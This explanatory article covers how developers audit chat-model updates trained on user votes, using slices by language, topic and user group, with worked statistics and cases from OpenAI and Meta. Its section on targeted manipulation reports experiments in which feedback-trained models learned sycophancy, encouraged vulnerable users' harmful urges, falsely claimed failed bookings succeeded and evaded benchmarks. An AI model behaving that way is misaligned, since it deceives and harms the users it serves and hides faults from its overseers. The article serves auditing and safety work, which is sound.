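# Slice-based auditing of language-model updates trained on user feedback

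## How user feedback enters a model update and where the update is checked

Companies that run chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude keep changing the underlying language model after release, partly based on feedback from users. Users can rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and sometimes the product shows two replies and lets them pick one. A user feedback signal is any user action that the developer records as approval or disapproval of a reply. A feedback-trained update is a new version of a deployed model whose training used such signals.

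An update trained on user feedback can raise average satisfaction and still make the model behave worse in one language or on one topic. Slice-based auditing means comparing the old and new versions separately on many subsets of conversations and users to look for such problems.

### Six terms and a bakery

A bakery chain that changes its bread recipe has much the same problem and can illustrate all the basic terms.

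- A slice is a subset of prompts, conversations or users that share a stated property, such as a language or a topic. The customers of the bakery's seaside branches are a slice.
- An aggregate metric is one number averaged over all slices, each weighted by its share of the test set or traffic. The chain's average customer rating is one, and a busy branch moves it more than a quiet one.
- A regression is a change from the old version to the new one that makes behaviour worse by a stated standard, as opposed to merely different. If the chain promises bread that keeps for three days, a loaf that goes mouldy after two in damp sea air is a regression, while a darker crust is only a change.
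- An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's replies. The bakery's counterpart is a baker who marks another baker's loaves, quickly and cheaply, but who went to the same school and may have the same blind spots.
- An A/B test is a randomised comparison in which some users get the new version and others the old, to estimate the effect of the change. The bakery would toss a coin for each customer and hand over the old loaf or the new one.
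- A canary cohort is a small group of users or share of traffic that receives the new version first, so that the developer can find harm and stop early. The bakery would sell the new bread in two branches for a week before the others got it.

Suppose 19 in 20 of a chain's customers shop inland and the rest shop at the seaside. After a recipe change, the average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.2 inland but falls from 4.0 to 3.0 at the seaside. The chain's overall average still rises to 4.14, so a manager who reads only that number will keep the new recipe.

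The question for chat models is what a developer must measure, and for which users, before it can claim that an update made nobody's experience materially worse. That standard is hard to meet at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reports that about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in April 2025, so a slice with 1% of them would include five million people.

### From the existing model to a candidate

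OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains, checks and releases ChatGPT updates. OpenAI published it that May, after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

An update starts from an existing model that has already learned language and general knowledge from a very large body of text, and redoes the later training, known as post-training. RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* describes post-training as the last training stage before release and the quickest place to add a feature, because it is faster and cheaper than the earlier stages.

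Post-training at OpenAI has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to imitate a broad set of good replies that people or earlier models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each such score is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written description of intended behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. In the simplest scheme the total score of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum:

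$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x,y)$$

Adding a signal to this sum reduces the others' share of the total weight, even if their own weights stay the same. Suppose helpfulness has weight 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the developer adds a signal from user votes with weight 0.3. Helpfulness then falls from 70% to 54% of the total weight, and safety from 30% to 23%. OpenAI came to believe that its April 2025 update went wrong partly because a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal.

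The company often tests many small training adjustments one at a time and then merges them into a single candidate. The separate tests cannot detect an effect that appears only when the adjustments are combined, so the merged candidate needs its own checks.

### How votes become training data

The usual route is to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would vote on a reply they have never seen. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, set out how Meta did this for its assistant, Meta AI. Their signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. They took a million replies from live traffic, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation, and labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A small language model then trained to output the probability $p$ of a heart by minimising the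 standard loss for yes-or-no labels:

$$-\left[\, s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p) \,\right]$$

where $s$ is the label. A label of 0 mostly means silence. Plenty of people who liked a reply never pressed anything, and their replies went into the data with the same label as the bad ones.

During reinforcement learning, the chat model wrote four replies per prompt, and the update used the one with the highest score. The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. They then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

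| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (live) | Change in helpfulness score (offline) | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column comes from users' tendency to give hearts when a conversation is ending pleasantly. Training on hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye, in some cases at every turn.

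About 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a 28% increase means that a million prompts yield roughly 1,280 hearts under the aggressive version, compared with 1,000 under the old one. The difference of 280 hearts is statistically significant ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}$), but for more than 99.8% of the prompts, users gave no heart under either version.

A developer can also skip the reward model and use the votes to label replies directly. The developer adds replies with a thumbs-up to the fine-tuning data as examples to imitate, and either drops replies with a thumbs-down or uses them in a training method that makes such replies less likely. This is simpler, but there is no reward model to smooth out careless or malicious votes before they affect the model.

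*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, takes an intermediate approach. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team generated several replies to each real prompt, ranked them with reward models, and fine-tuned on the top reply if its score passed a threshold. A model that predicted thumbs-up helped with the ranking, but the team judged it unfit to guide reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also vote at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Han and colleagues had found that a modest weight on hearts worked in a different product, so the two teams disagree on how far a model can be optimised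 directly for votes, though neither thought votes safe as the main reward.

### What the votes leave out

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that explicit feedback of any kind often covers less than a few percent of interactions. The 0.1% rate of heart reactions is at the low end.

They are also unpaired. When a developer pays annotators, it usually shows them two replies to the same prompt and trains the reward model on the loss

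$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores counts. Whatever makes a prompt pleasant or annoying in itself raises or lowers both scores and cancels. A thumbs vote has no second reply to compare with, so nothing cancels. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative votes differed a good deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict votes fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply at all.

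Users also choose whether to vote, so the votes may not represent all users. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 1,700 are not, and that 1% of the satisfied and 9.5% of the dissatisfied vote. The developer gets 83 thumbs-up and about 161 thumbs-down, which suggests that 34% of users are satisfied when 83% are. The voting rates are invented to reproduce the 34% and 83% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for one production system. They took those percentages from an earlier filing on their own method, which they say had no reproducible validation, so the percentages illustrate how large the gap can get and are probably not typical.

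Their own experiment used simulated votes on a public dataset and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. The naive average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to 4–13 points, but only when the analysts supplied rough prior knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Without that knowledge, the corrected estimates were still off by 22 to 33 points.

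Much less is known about who the voters are. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 63% were men and over three quarters were between 18 and 34. They recruited through social media, technical forums and a paid panel of fluent English speakers, so these shares can't be generalised to all voters. They also analysed the feedback buttons and concluded that the interface encourages quick individual verdicts on single replies and discourages discussion among users. A user can mark a bad answer with a thumbs-down but can't easily use it to report that the assistant serves everyone in their region badly.

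When a user gives a thumbs vote, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the conversation, which protects the voter's privacy and presumably makes votes easier to sort by what the conversation contains, such as its language, than by user. The Claude 4 models also drew on data from users who had opted in, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

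### Checks before and after release

Once OpenAI has a candidate, it runs offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. According to the May 2025 account, these covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track overall progress than to block a release. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

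Offline scores can underrate or overrate a model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that received user feedback resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models without it, yet LLM judges often preferred the replies written without feedback. The experiment involved no training, so extending its result to feedback-trained updates is only a conjecture, though a reasonable one. Nie and colleagues saw the opposite error. Their twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in live use. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

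The next check is expert review, in which people who know the intended behaviour do open-ended testing and report a judgement instead of a score. At OpenAI, these reviewers are staff who know the Model Spec well. This standard also changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that covered, among other things, how to handle false premises. A claim that an update caused no regressions therefore needs to give the dates of both the standard and the model.

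The last check before general release is a small A/B test. OpenAI compared aggregate metrics for thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test is circular for any update trained on feedback, because if training rewarded replies that win votes, the update should do well on votes whether or not its replies got better. Han and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's scores and the rate of heart reactions from live users over ten model versions, but none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts.

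The developer then releases the update, monitors it, and reverses it if necessary. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to all users over two days in April 2025. After two more days of monitoring, it first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, because that could take effect within hours. Fully restoring the old model took about another 24 hours.

### Newer accounts of the process

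OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer description of the whole sequence. The closest equivalent from another laboratory is *CharacterFlywheel*, dated March 2026, although the releases it covers ended in April 2025. The team balances its training data by language, region, purpose and conversation length, and limits any single character to 3% of the data. The release test is coarser. Each new version goes to about 10% of traffic for seven days, with another 10% as the control, and the primary results are averages of how regularly and how much people engage. Balanced training data does not guarantee balanced results, and those two averages could not reveal a failure in one language. The team found one such failure by studying live traffic, where the model was answering Hindi speakers in English.

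*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a step that OpenAI has added to its checks. The company takes recent real conversations, deletes the old model's reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts undesired behaviours to forecast how often they will occur after release. It then compared these forecasts with live traffic for 20 kinds of behaviour across several GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow such use of their data. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and a few were off by far more. This method improves on hand-written test prompts because its mix of conversations is close to what users actually send.

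The forecasts are for traffic as a whole, though, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault confined to a slice with 1% of messages would therefore have to occur in at least one of every 2,000 messages there before the overall count could reliably show it. Replaying more conversations from that slice would lower the threshold, but only if someone had identified the slice beforehand.

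## Why feedback training can harm one group while the average improves

A narrow shift is a change in behaviour that is concentrated in one or a few slices and has little or no visible effect on the aggregate metric. Some narrow shifts are good, such as an update that fixes grammar mistakes in Croatian and changes nothing else. Harmful ones are easy to miss because a small slice has little effect on the average, and training on votes can produce them in at least three ways.

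### A large loss in a small slice

Let $w_i$ be the weight of slice $i$, and let $\Delta_i$ be the change in its score from the old version to the new. If the weights stay the same, the aggregate metric changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_i w_i \, \Delta_i$$

Suppose a slice with 2% of the traffic falls from 90% good replies to 50%, while everyone else gains one point:

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-40) = 0.98 - 0.80 = +0.18 \text{ points}$$

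The slice would have to lose more than 49 points before the aggregate fell at all.

Nie and colleagues found a real case with two slices. The twelfth version of their model won 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers (contractors, user researchers and content specialists). The unweighted average is 57.2%, which would not have looked worrying. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the user traffic behind its reward model, and now also treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning.

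### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group reverses when someone pools the groups. The cause is a change in the mix of users. In this invented example, replies get worse in both languages and many Croatian speakers stop using the product:

| | Old share of traffic | Old score | New share of traffic | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 90% | 95% | 89% |
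| Croatian | 20% | 70% | 5% | 68% |
| All | 100% | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The average rises by two points although nobody's replies improved. In the 2% example, the average rose because replies to 98% of the traffic improved.

A developer can correct for Simpson's paradox by applying the old traffic shares to the new scores. In this example, that gives an average of 84.8%, a fall of 1.2 points. This correction doesn't help with a narrow shift, because the traffic shares didn't change.

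A randomised A/B test starts with the same mix of users in both groups, but the mix can change if the new version drives some of them away. This can distort one of the two engagement metrics that Nie and colleagues use, "depth", which divides total engagement by the number of users who engaged at all. If 90 users send 20 messages each and 10 users send 5 each, depth is 18.5. If those 10 stop using the product, depth rises to 20. The other metric, "breadth", measures how regularly users engage and counts the inactive ones, so it would fall. But if only 1% of users quit, breadth falls by only about 1%, and a small gain among the rest would offset that.

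### Some groups vote more harshly than others

Suppose a chat model's replies are equally good in English and Croatian, but English speakers approve of 90% of the replies they vote on and Croatian speakers of only 70%. (Both rates are invented.) The developer pools the votes and fits a reward model to them with the yes-or-no loss. That loss is lowest when the predicted probability of approval matches the observed rate for each recognisable kind of reply, and language is very easy to recognise. The model's raw score is the log-odds of approval, so it settles at

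$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20 \text{ for English}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85 \text{ for Croatian}$$

Croatian text ends up 1.35 points behind for no reason except that its readers are stricter.

Meta's heart predictor is a reward model of this kind. Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a similar one on thumbs votes for the April 2025 update. Han and colleagues left their heart-reaction data largely unfiltered to avoid introducing their own biases. That choice also preserves any difference in voting habits between groups.

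The gap does no damage as long as every candidate reply to a Croatian prompt is in Croatian, because all the candidates get the same penalty. It can do damage if the chat model occasionally answers a Croatian prompt in English. The prompt and the reply are nearly always in the same language in the training data, so it's impossible to tell from the votes whether low approval goes with Croatian prompts or with Croatian replies. If $b$ is the penalty for a Croatian prompt and $c$ is the penalty for a Croatian reply, any split with $b + c = -1.35$ fits the data equally well. If the whole penalty is assigned to the prompt, an English reply gains nothing. If it is assigned to the reply, an English reply scores 1.35 higher than an equally good Croatian one, and with an even split it scores about 0.68 higher.

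Reinforcement learning can turn such a lead into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually penalise the new model for drifting from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. In the idealised solution, the odds of an English reply grow by a factor of $e^{1.35/\beta}$. If the model initially answers 1% of Croatian prompts in English, that share rises to about 4% with $\beta = 1$, 69% with $\beta = 0.25$, and almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$. This assumes that votes are the only reward. A helpfulness signal that gives lower scores to English answers to Croatian questions would counteract the shift, which is one reason diluting the other signals is risky.

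Some obvious corrections fail:

| Correction | Largest unearned lead of an English reply to a Croatian prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 1.35 |
| More Croatian votes of the usual kind | 1.35 |
| Scoring several replies to the same prompt against each other | 1.35 |
| Centring the votes by language before fitting | 0 |

Collecting more Croatian votes doesn't help because the approval rate stays at 70% however many people vote. Votes on English replies to Croatian prompts would help separate $b$ from $c$, but few such replies exist before the problem begins.

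In standard reinforcement learning, the chat model writes several replies to one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average cancels $b$, which all the replies share, but not $c$. For example, a Croatian prompt might get four equally good replies, three in Croatian that each score 0.85 and one in English that scores 2.20. The English reply is 1.01 above the average and the others are 0.34 below it, so training favours English. Some methods also divide by the group's standard deviation. The English reply then gets +1.73 whether the original gap was 1.35 or 0.01, so if the replies are otherwise equal, shrinking the gap does not reduce the advantage for English.

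Comparison does work if it happens at the voting stage, because a user's harshness cancels when they choose between two Croatian replies.

Centring means fitting a baseline for each language first and training the reward model only on what the baseline leaves unexplained. Equally good replies then score 0 in both languages, assuming that replies in the two languages are equally good on average. If Croatian speakers approve of only 70% because their replies are worse, centring removes the evidence of that. This does little harm in training, where the useful comparison is between one Croatian reply and another. On a monitoring dashboard it would be a bad mistake, because Croatian would look fine even if its replies were worse.

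To tell whether low ratings come from strict voters or bad replies, a developer needs other people to judge the same replies. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a paper on a chatbot that Meta opened to the public, includes such a check, in which crowdworkers disagreed with 30% of users' likes and 21% of their dislikes. Repeating this check for each language would show whether Croatian speakers vote down replies that outside graders consider good. The graders would have to know Croatian well, and they have grading habits of their own that could affect the comparison.

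### The story that ChatGPT stopped speaking Croatian

A well-known anecdote describes this kind of harm. *Lost in Translation*, an article by the translation company Ciklopea, says that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" after Croatian users downvoted too many of its replies. Ciklopea calls this a popular story from the AI community and gives no source, date or model version. There appears to be no public first-hand account from OpenAI or anyone who worked on the model. The mechanism is plausible, but the story is hearsay, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a documented incident.

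The usual account of the switch from Croatian to English also leaves out a step. Downvotes on Croatian replies can cause that switch through a reward model only if the language model already answers some Croatian prompts in English and the reward model prefers those answers.

Ciklopea itself points to two other possible causes: the shortage of good training text in Croatian and the language's closeness to Serbian, Bosnian and Slovenian, which models tend to blend. *Hrvat otkrio neobičnu promjenu na ChatGPT-u*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list about complaints over GPT-5.3 Instant (released in March 2026), mentions users who asked for Croatian in the Latin alphabet and got Cyrillic. That looks like confusion with Serbian, and the article doesn't link it to votes.

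The two explanations make different predictions. If votes cause the drift, it should begin with a feedback-trained update, favour languages whose speakers vote generously, and be worst where approval rates are lowest. If blending causes it, the drift should favour neighbouring languages and could occur without votes. OpenAI could use its own logs to check which explanation fits.

### The model learns whom to please

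Groups also differ in what they approve of, and some users will reward a reply that harms them. The founding experiment on this is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes because it learns from single replies labelled good or bad. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the team trained it on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

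The simulated users came in four settings, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action-advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Omit the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
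| Political-questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but every simulated user in these runs gave exploitable feedback. This is especially unrealistic for therapy-talk, where many people would prefer honest advice, so the team repeated the therapy-talk setting with two kinds of user. Users whose background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those whose text implied independence rewarded sound advice.

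Even when just 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the trained model encouraged harmful urges in that group and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares of vulnerable users. It also persisted when the team stopped telling the model that these users were gullible, so the model could rely on other cues.

A simplified calculation shows why training leads to this outcome. Suppose 98% of users like sound advice, 2% like encouragement, and all of them approve of every reply of the kind they like and no other. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, one that encourages everyone gets 2%, and one that gives each group what it likes gets 100%. The developer sees approval rise from 98% to 100%, with the entire increase coming from harmful replies.

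Splitting the votes by slice makes them more misleading here. Approval among vulnerable users rises from 0 to 100%, so in the table the harmed group would appear to have benefited most from the update.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether published benchmarks would catch the problem. Even when all users had given exploitable feedback, the trained models' sycophancy and toxicity scores often did not change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's, probably because benchmark prompts lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

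The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk but improved the benchmark scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Removing conversations that an LLM judge considered harmful often helped, but in booking-assistance the model stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging users from making them. LLM judges recognised the blatant behaviour in therapy-talk and political-questions when given replies to prompts like those used in training, but they often missed subtler behaviour.

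It is hard to say how far this carries over to a commercial product. The users were language models instructed by the experimenters, who describe the action-advice setup as unrealistic. Simulated users also supply as much feedback as the experimenters want. At the 0.1% rate of heart reactions on Meta AI, a million replies would yield about 20 hearts from a group that makes up 2% of users, and a reward model may not learn much from 20 examples. The number could be higher, since vulnerable users might vote more often than others.

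Other evidence supports taking the result seriously. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers. Those models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that work on the average evaluator. Users reveal far more about themselves in conversation, and a product with memory may keep that information. The experiment shows that the incentive exists and that ordinary tests can miss the behaviour it produces, but it can't show how common such targeting is.

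In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. Lambert takes this to mean that the effect was confined to some users' settings, and notes that testing for it would require artificial user profiles, which could never cover all normal use. He also speculates about whether the withdrawn model might have been much better for most conversations but useless for personal reflection and debate, which would be a narrow change limited to certain topics.

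### Behaviour spreads from one setting to another

All users of a model usually share one set of weights, so votes from one slice can change the replies in another. These changes are often improvements. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) trained Aya-23-8B, an open model covering 23 languages, on preferences between replies. English preferences alone improved its replies in other languages. With a few more languages in the preference data, win rates reached up to 54.9% in languages still absent from the data.

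Bad habits can spread in the same way. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour learned in one variant of a setting consistently appeared in the other variants, and often in different settings. A habit of mentioning goblins spread similarly in OpenAI's models. The mid-conversation goodbyes that Han and colleagues observed are probably another example.

Slices that cast few votes are the most exposed. Suppose the model has one level of enthusiasm for all conversations, from 0 to 10. Users in casual chat like it best at 8, and people with medical questions are best served by 3. If 95% of the votes come from casual chat, and dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the preferred level, training settles at the vote-weighted average:

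$$0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 3 = 7.75$$

If the old model was at 5, the new model serves casual users almost perfectly, but it is 4.75 points from the best level for medical users, up from 2.

A more capable model could solve this problem by learning to use 8 in one case and 3 in the other. But the same ability to tell conversations apart also lets a model target vulnerable users. An auditor therefore has to check two kinds of slice. Those that supplied most of the votes may show behaviour that wins approval by doing harm, and those that supplied hardly any may show habits the model picked up elsewhere.

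### "The average improved and no safety score fell, so no group was harmed"

Developers may never write this argument down, but a release decision based on A/B results and safety evaluations relies on something like it.

Suppose every slice begins at 90% good replies and the average then rises by one point. No slice can gain more than 10 points, so a slice with half the traffic can have lost at most 8. But a slice with 9% of the traffic could have fallen from 90% to zero if all the other traffic gained the full 10 points. A higher average is therefore decent evidence that a large slice, such as English, has not become much worse, but almost no evidence of this for a small one, such as Croatian. The evidence is weaker still if the average is calculated from user votes and the update was also trained on votes.

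The claim that no safety score fell often means only that no drop was large enough to detect. For example, suppose the old model fails on 2% of 500 test prompts and the new one fails on 4%. If the results are treated as two independent samples, the difference is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a cautious analyst would report no significant change even though the failure rate had doubled.

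The argument also assumes that the safety tests cover the kind of harm the update caused. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy in April 2025. The software developer Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, quotes the company's admission that offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. He considers OpenAI's decision to trust the test results over the testers the biggest mistake. As far as OpenAI could measure, both premises of the argument were true, but the update was still harmful. Users complained widely within days, so the fault wasn't confined to a small slice. Since the checks missed a fault that broad, they can hardly give much assurance about harm to a single slice.

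The last assumption, that harm lowers some score, fails when the harmed users are pleased. A person who is told that a booking succeeded may give a thumbs-up and learn only at the airport that it didn't. Breaking down the votes more finely won't reveal the problem. The developer has to check something that doesn't depend on the user's approval, in this case whether the booking exists.

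## Choosing slices and finding the ones nobody listed

A developer can check whether bookings exist only if someone has thought to check for them. Most audits therefore start from a list of slices written in advance. Such lists have gaps, so researchers have built several kinds of software to find unlisted slices or changes in behaviour.

### What makes a slice useful

A slice is worth auditing if the developer can tell which conversations belong to it before seeing how the new version behaves, if it contains enough conversations to measure, and if someone can act on the result.

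"Users who pressed thumbs-down" is a bad slice because the update affects who presses the button, so the developer would be judging the two versions on different people. Conversation length has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 conversations with the old version run past 20 turns, and 80 of them go well. The new version ends every reply with a question, which keeps another 100 casual chats going past 20 turns, and 95 of those go well. The slice's score rises from 80% to 87.5% (175 of 200), even though the conversations that would have been long anyway went no better than before.

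The usual slices all have a safe definition that avoids this:

| Slice | Safe way to assign it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | From the user's messages before the reply | A classifier that also reads the reply may sort the two versions' replies into different topics |
| New or heavy user | From activity before the release | The new version changes how much people chat |
| Age band or subscription | From the account on the release date | People subscribe or cancel because of the update |
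| Personality, memory or voice | From the setting when the conversation began | Users change the setting because they dislike the new replies |
| Conversation length | From the number of turns before the reply under test | The new version makes conversations longer or shorter |

Size matters because small samples are noisy. If a developer grades $n$ replies from each version and both fail at a rate of about $p$, the standard error of the difference is

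$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a failure rate of 5% and 400 replies per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions' failure rates is 1.5 percentage points, so the developer can't distinguish a change of less than about 3 points from noise. With 100 replies per version, the limit is about 6 points.

People who build slicing tools often want large slices for a different reason. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) looked for slices that were interpretable, large and problematic, and they wanted large ones because those affect the model's overall quality most. Google's *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) let the user set a minimum slice size for the same reason. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to raise the average, but in an audit for harm to small groups, it would exclude those groups. The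 only good reason to leave out a small slice is that its results would be too noisy, and the developer can often fix that by collecting more conversations from it.

A slice is actionable if a team could respond to a bad result by, for example, adding training data for a topic, switching off a personality or delaying the release for some users. A slice defined only as "conversations in cluster 417" is not actionable until someone works out what those conversations have in common.

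### How intersections multiply

A fault may appear only where several properties meet, for example when new users ask medical questions in one language. With 20 languages, 30 topics and 5 user segments, there are

$$20 \times 30 \times 5 = 3{,}000$$

cells. Grading 400 replies per version in each cell would take 2.4 million grades. Adding eight personality settings and four length bands would bring the number of cells to 96,000.

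Real traffic is also uneven. If a language makes up 1% of traffic, a topic 2% and a segment 10%, and the three are independent, their intersection makes up 0.002%. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 20 from that intersection, and the developer would need to sample 20 million to get about 400.

Most developers will have to start with coarser slices. The same three properties give only 55 slices defined by one property and 850 defined by two. To see what these can reveal, suppose all 3,000 cells are the same size and the share of good replies falls by 40 points in just one of them:

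| Slice containing the bad cell | Cells in it | Fall in its score |
|---|---|---|
| Its language | 150 | 0.3 points |
| Its topic | 100 | 0.4 points |
| Its language and segment | 30 | 1.3 points |
| Its topic and segment | 20 | 2 points |
| Its language and topic | 5 | 8 points |

A breakdown by language and topic together would probably catch this fault, which breakdowns by one property would miss. A sensible plan is to check all single properties and all pairs, and to check triples only where a pair looks suspicious or someone has a specific worry. With hundreds of slices, some will look bad by chance.

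### Vulnerable users carry no label

Emotionally vulnerable users are the hardest group to slice by. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that they may be the people an update can harm most, but no account setting records that someone is lonely, manic or recently bereaved. A developer could infer this from their conversations, but a stored guess about a person's mental health is sensitive information that most users never agreed to provide, and it could leak or be used for other purposes. If the chat model could read the label, it would have another cue for which users to flatter.

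An audit can still work without a reliable label for each person if it has a set of conversations in which vulnerable users are much more common than usual. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations involve a vulnerable user, and a rough classifier flags 160 of these along with 490 (5%) of the others. Only about a quarter of the flagged conversations involve a vulnerable user. But if the share of good replies to vulnerable users falls by 40 points and nothing else changes, the share of good replies in the flagged group falls by almost 10 points, compared with 0.8 points in the whole sample.

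The classifier can work on one conversation at a time, without the user's identity, and the developer can discard the flags after calculating the totals. Classifying each conversation separately also makes sense because people can be vulnerable one week and fine the next. The classifier should use only what the user wrote before the reply under test. As with the bookings, the score must not depend on the user's approval.

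A classifier can miss signs its makers didn't think of. The model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues could also rely on cues subtler than explicit statements of distress, so a classifier trained on such statements might miss exactly the users such a model targets. In a product with memory, the relevant sign may also be in an earlier conversation that isn't part of the classifier's input.

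Artificial users avoid the privacy problem. The developer writes user profiles, including some with a memory of past crises, and runs conversations between these simulated users and both versions of the model. These tests can show that the new version treats a certain kind of user worse, but not how many real users are affected. It probably makes sense to use both methods, the classifier to find conversations typical of real distress and the profiles to test what happens when one detail changes.

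### Searching the recorded properties

When a model's behavior shifts unexpectedly in a narrow area, the developer may not know what changed or where. If the developer already has a score for each reply, such as whether it contained a factual error, only the location is unknown, and software can search for it.

Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues built, does this with recorded properties such as country or age band. It works as follows:

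1. List all slices defined by a single property.
2. Calculate how much worse the model does on each slice than on all other data, and set aside the slices where the gap is small.
3. Test the remaining slices for statistical significance, beginning with the largest, and report those that pass.
4. Add one more property to each slice that did not qualify, skip any that lie inside a slice already reported, and go back to step 2.
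5. Stop after finding as many slices as the user requested, or when there are none left to test.

One of the test cases was a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.35 for all 30,000 people but 0.56 for the 400 or so with doctorates.

To compare two versions of a model, the developer subtracts the old version's loss on each example from the new version's and searches for slices where this difference is high. The size of the gap in step 2 is

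$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{mean in the slice} - \text{mean elsewhere}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{slice}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{elsewhere}}^2}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Some of the experiments by Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, which would be too high for many chat problems. Suppose that in one slice the new version newly fails on 12% of prompts and newly succeeds on 2%, while elsewhere both figures are 2%. The failure rate in the slice has risen by 10 points, which would be alarming, but $\phi$ is only about 0.34. Slice Finder would set the slice aside and look for smaller slices within it.

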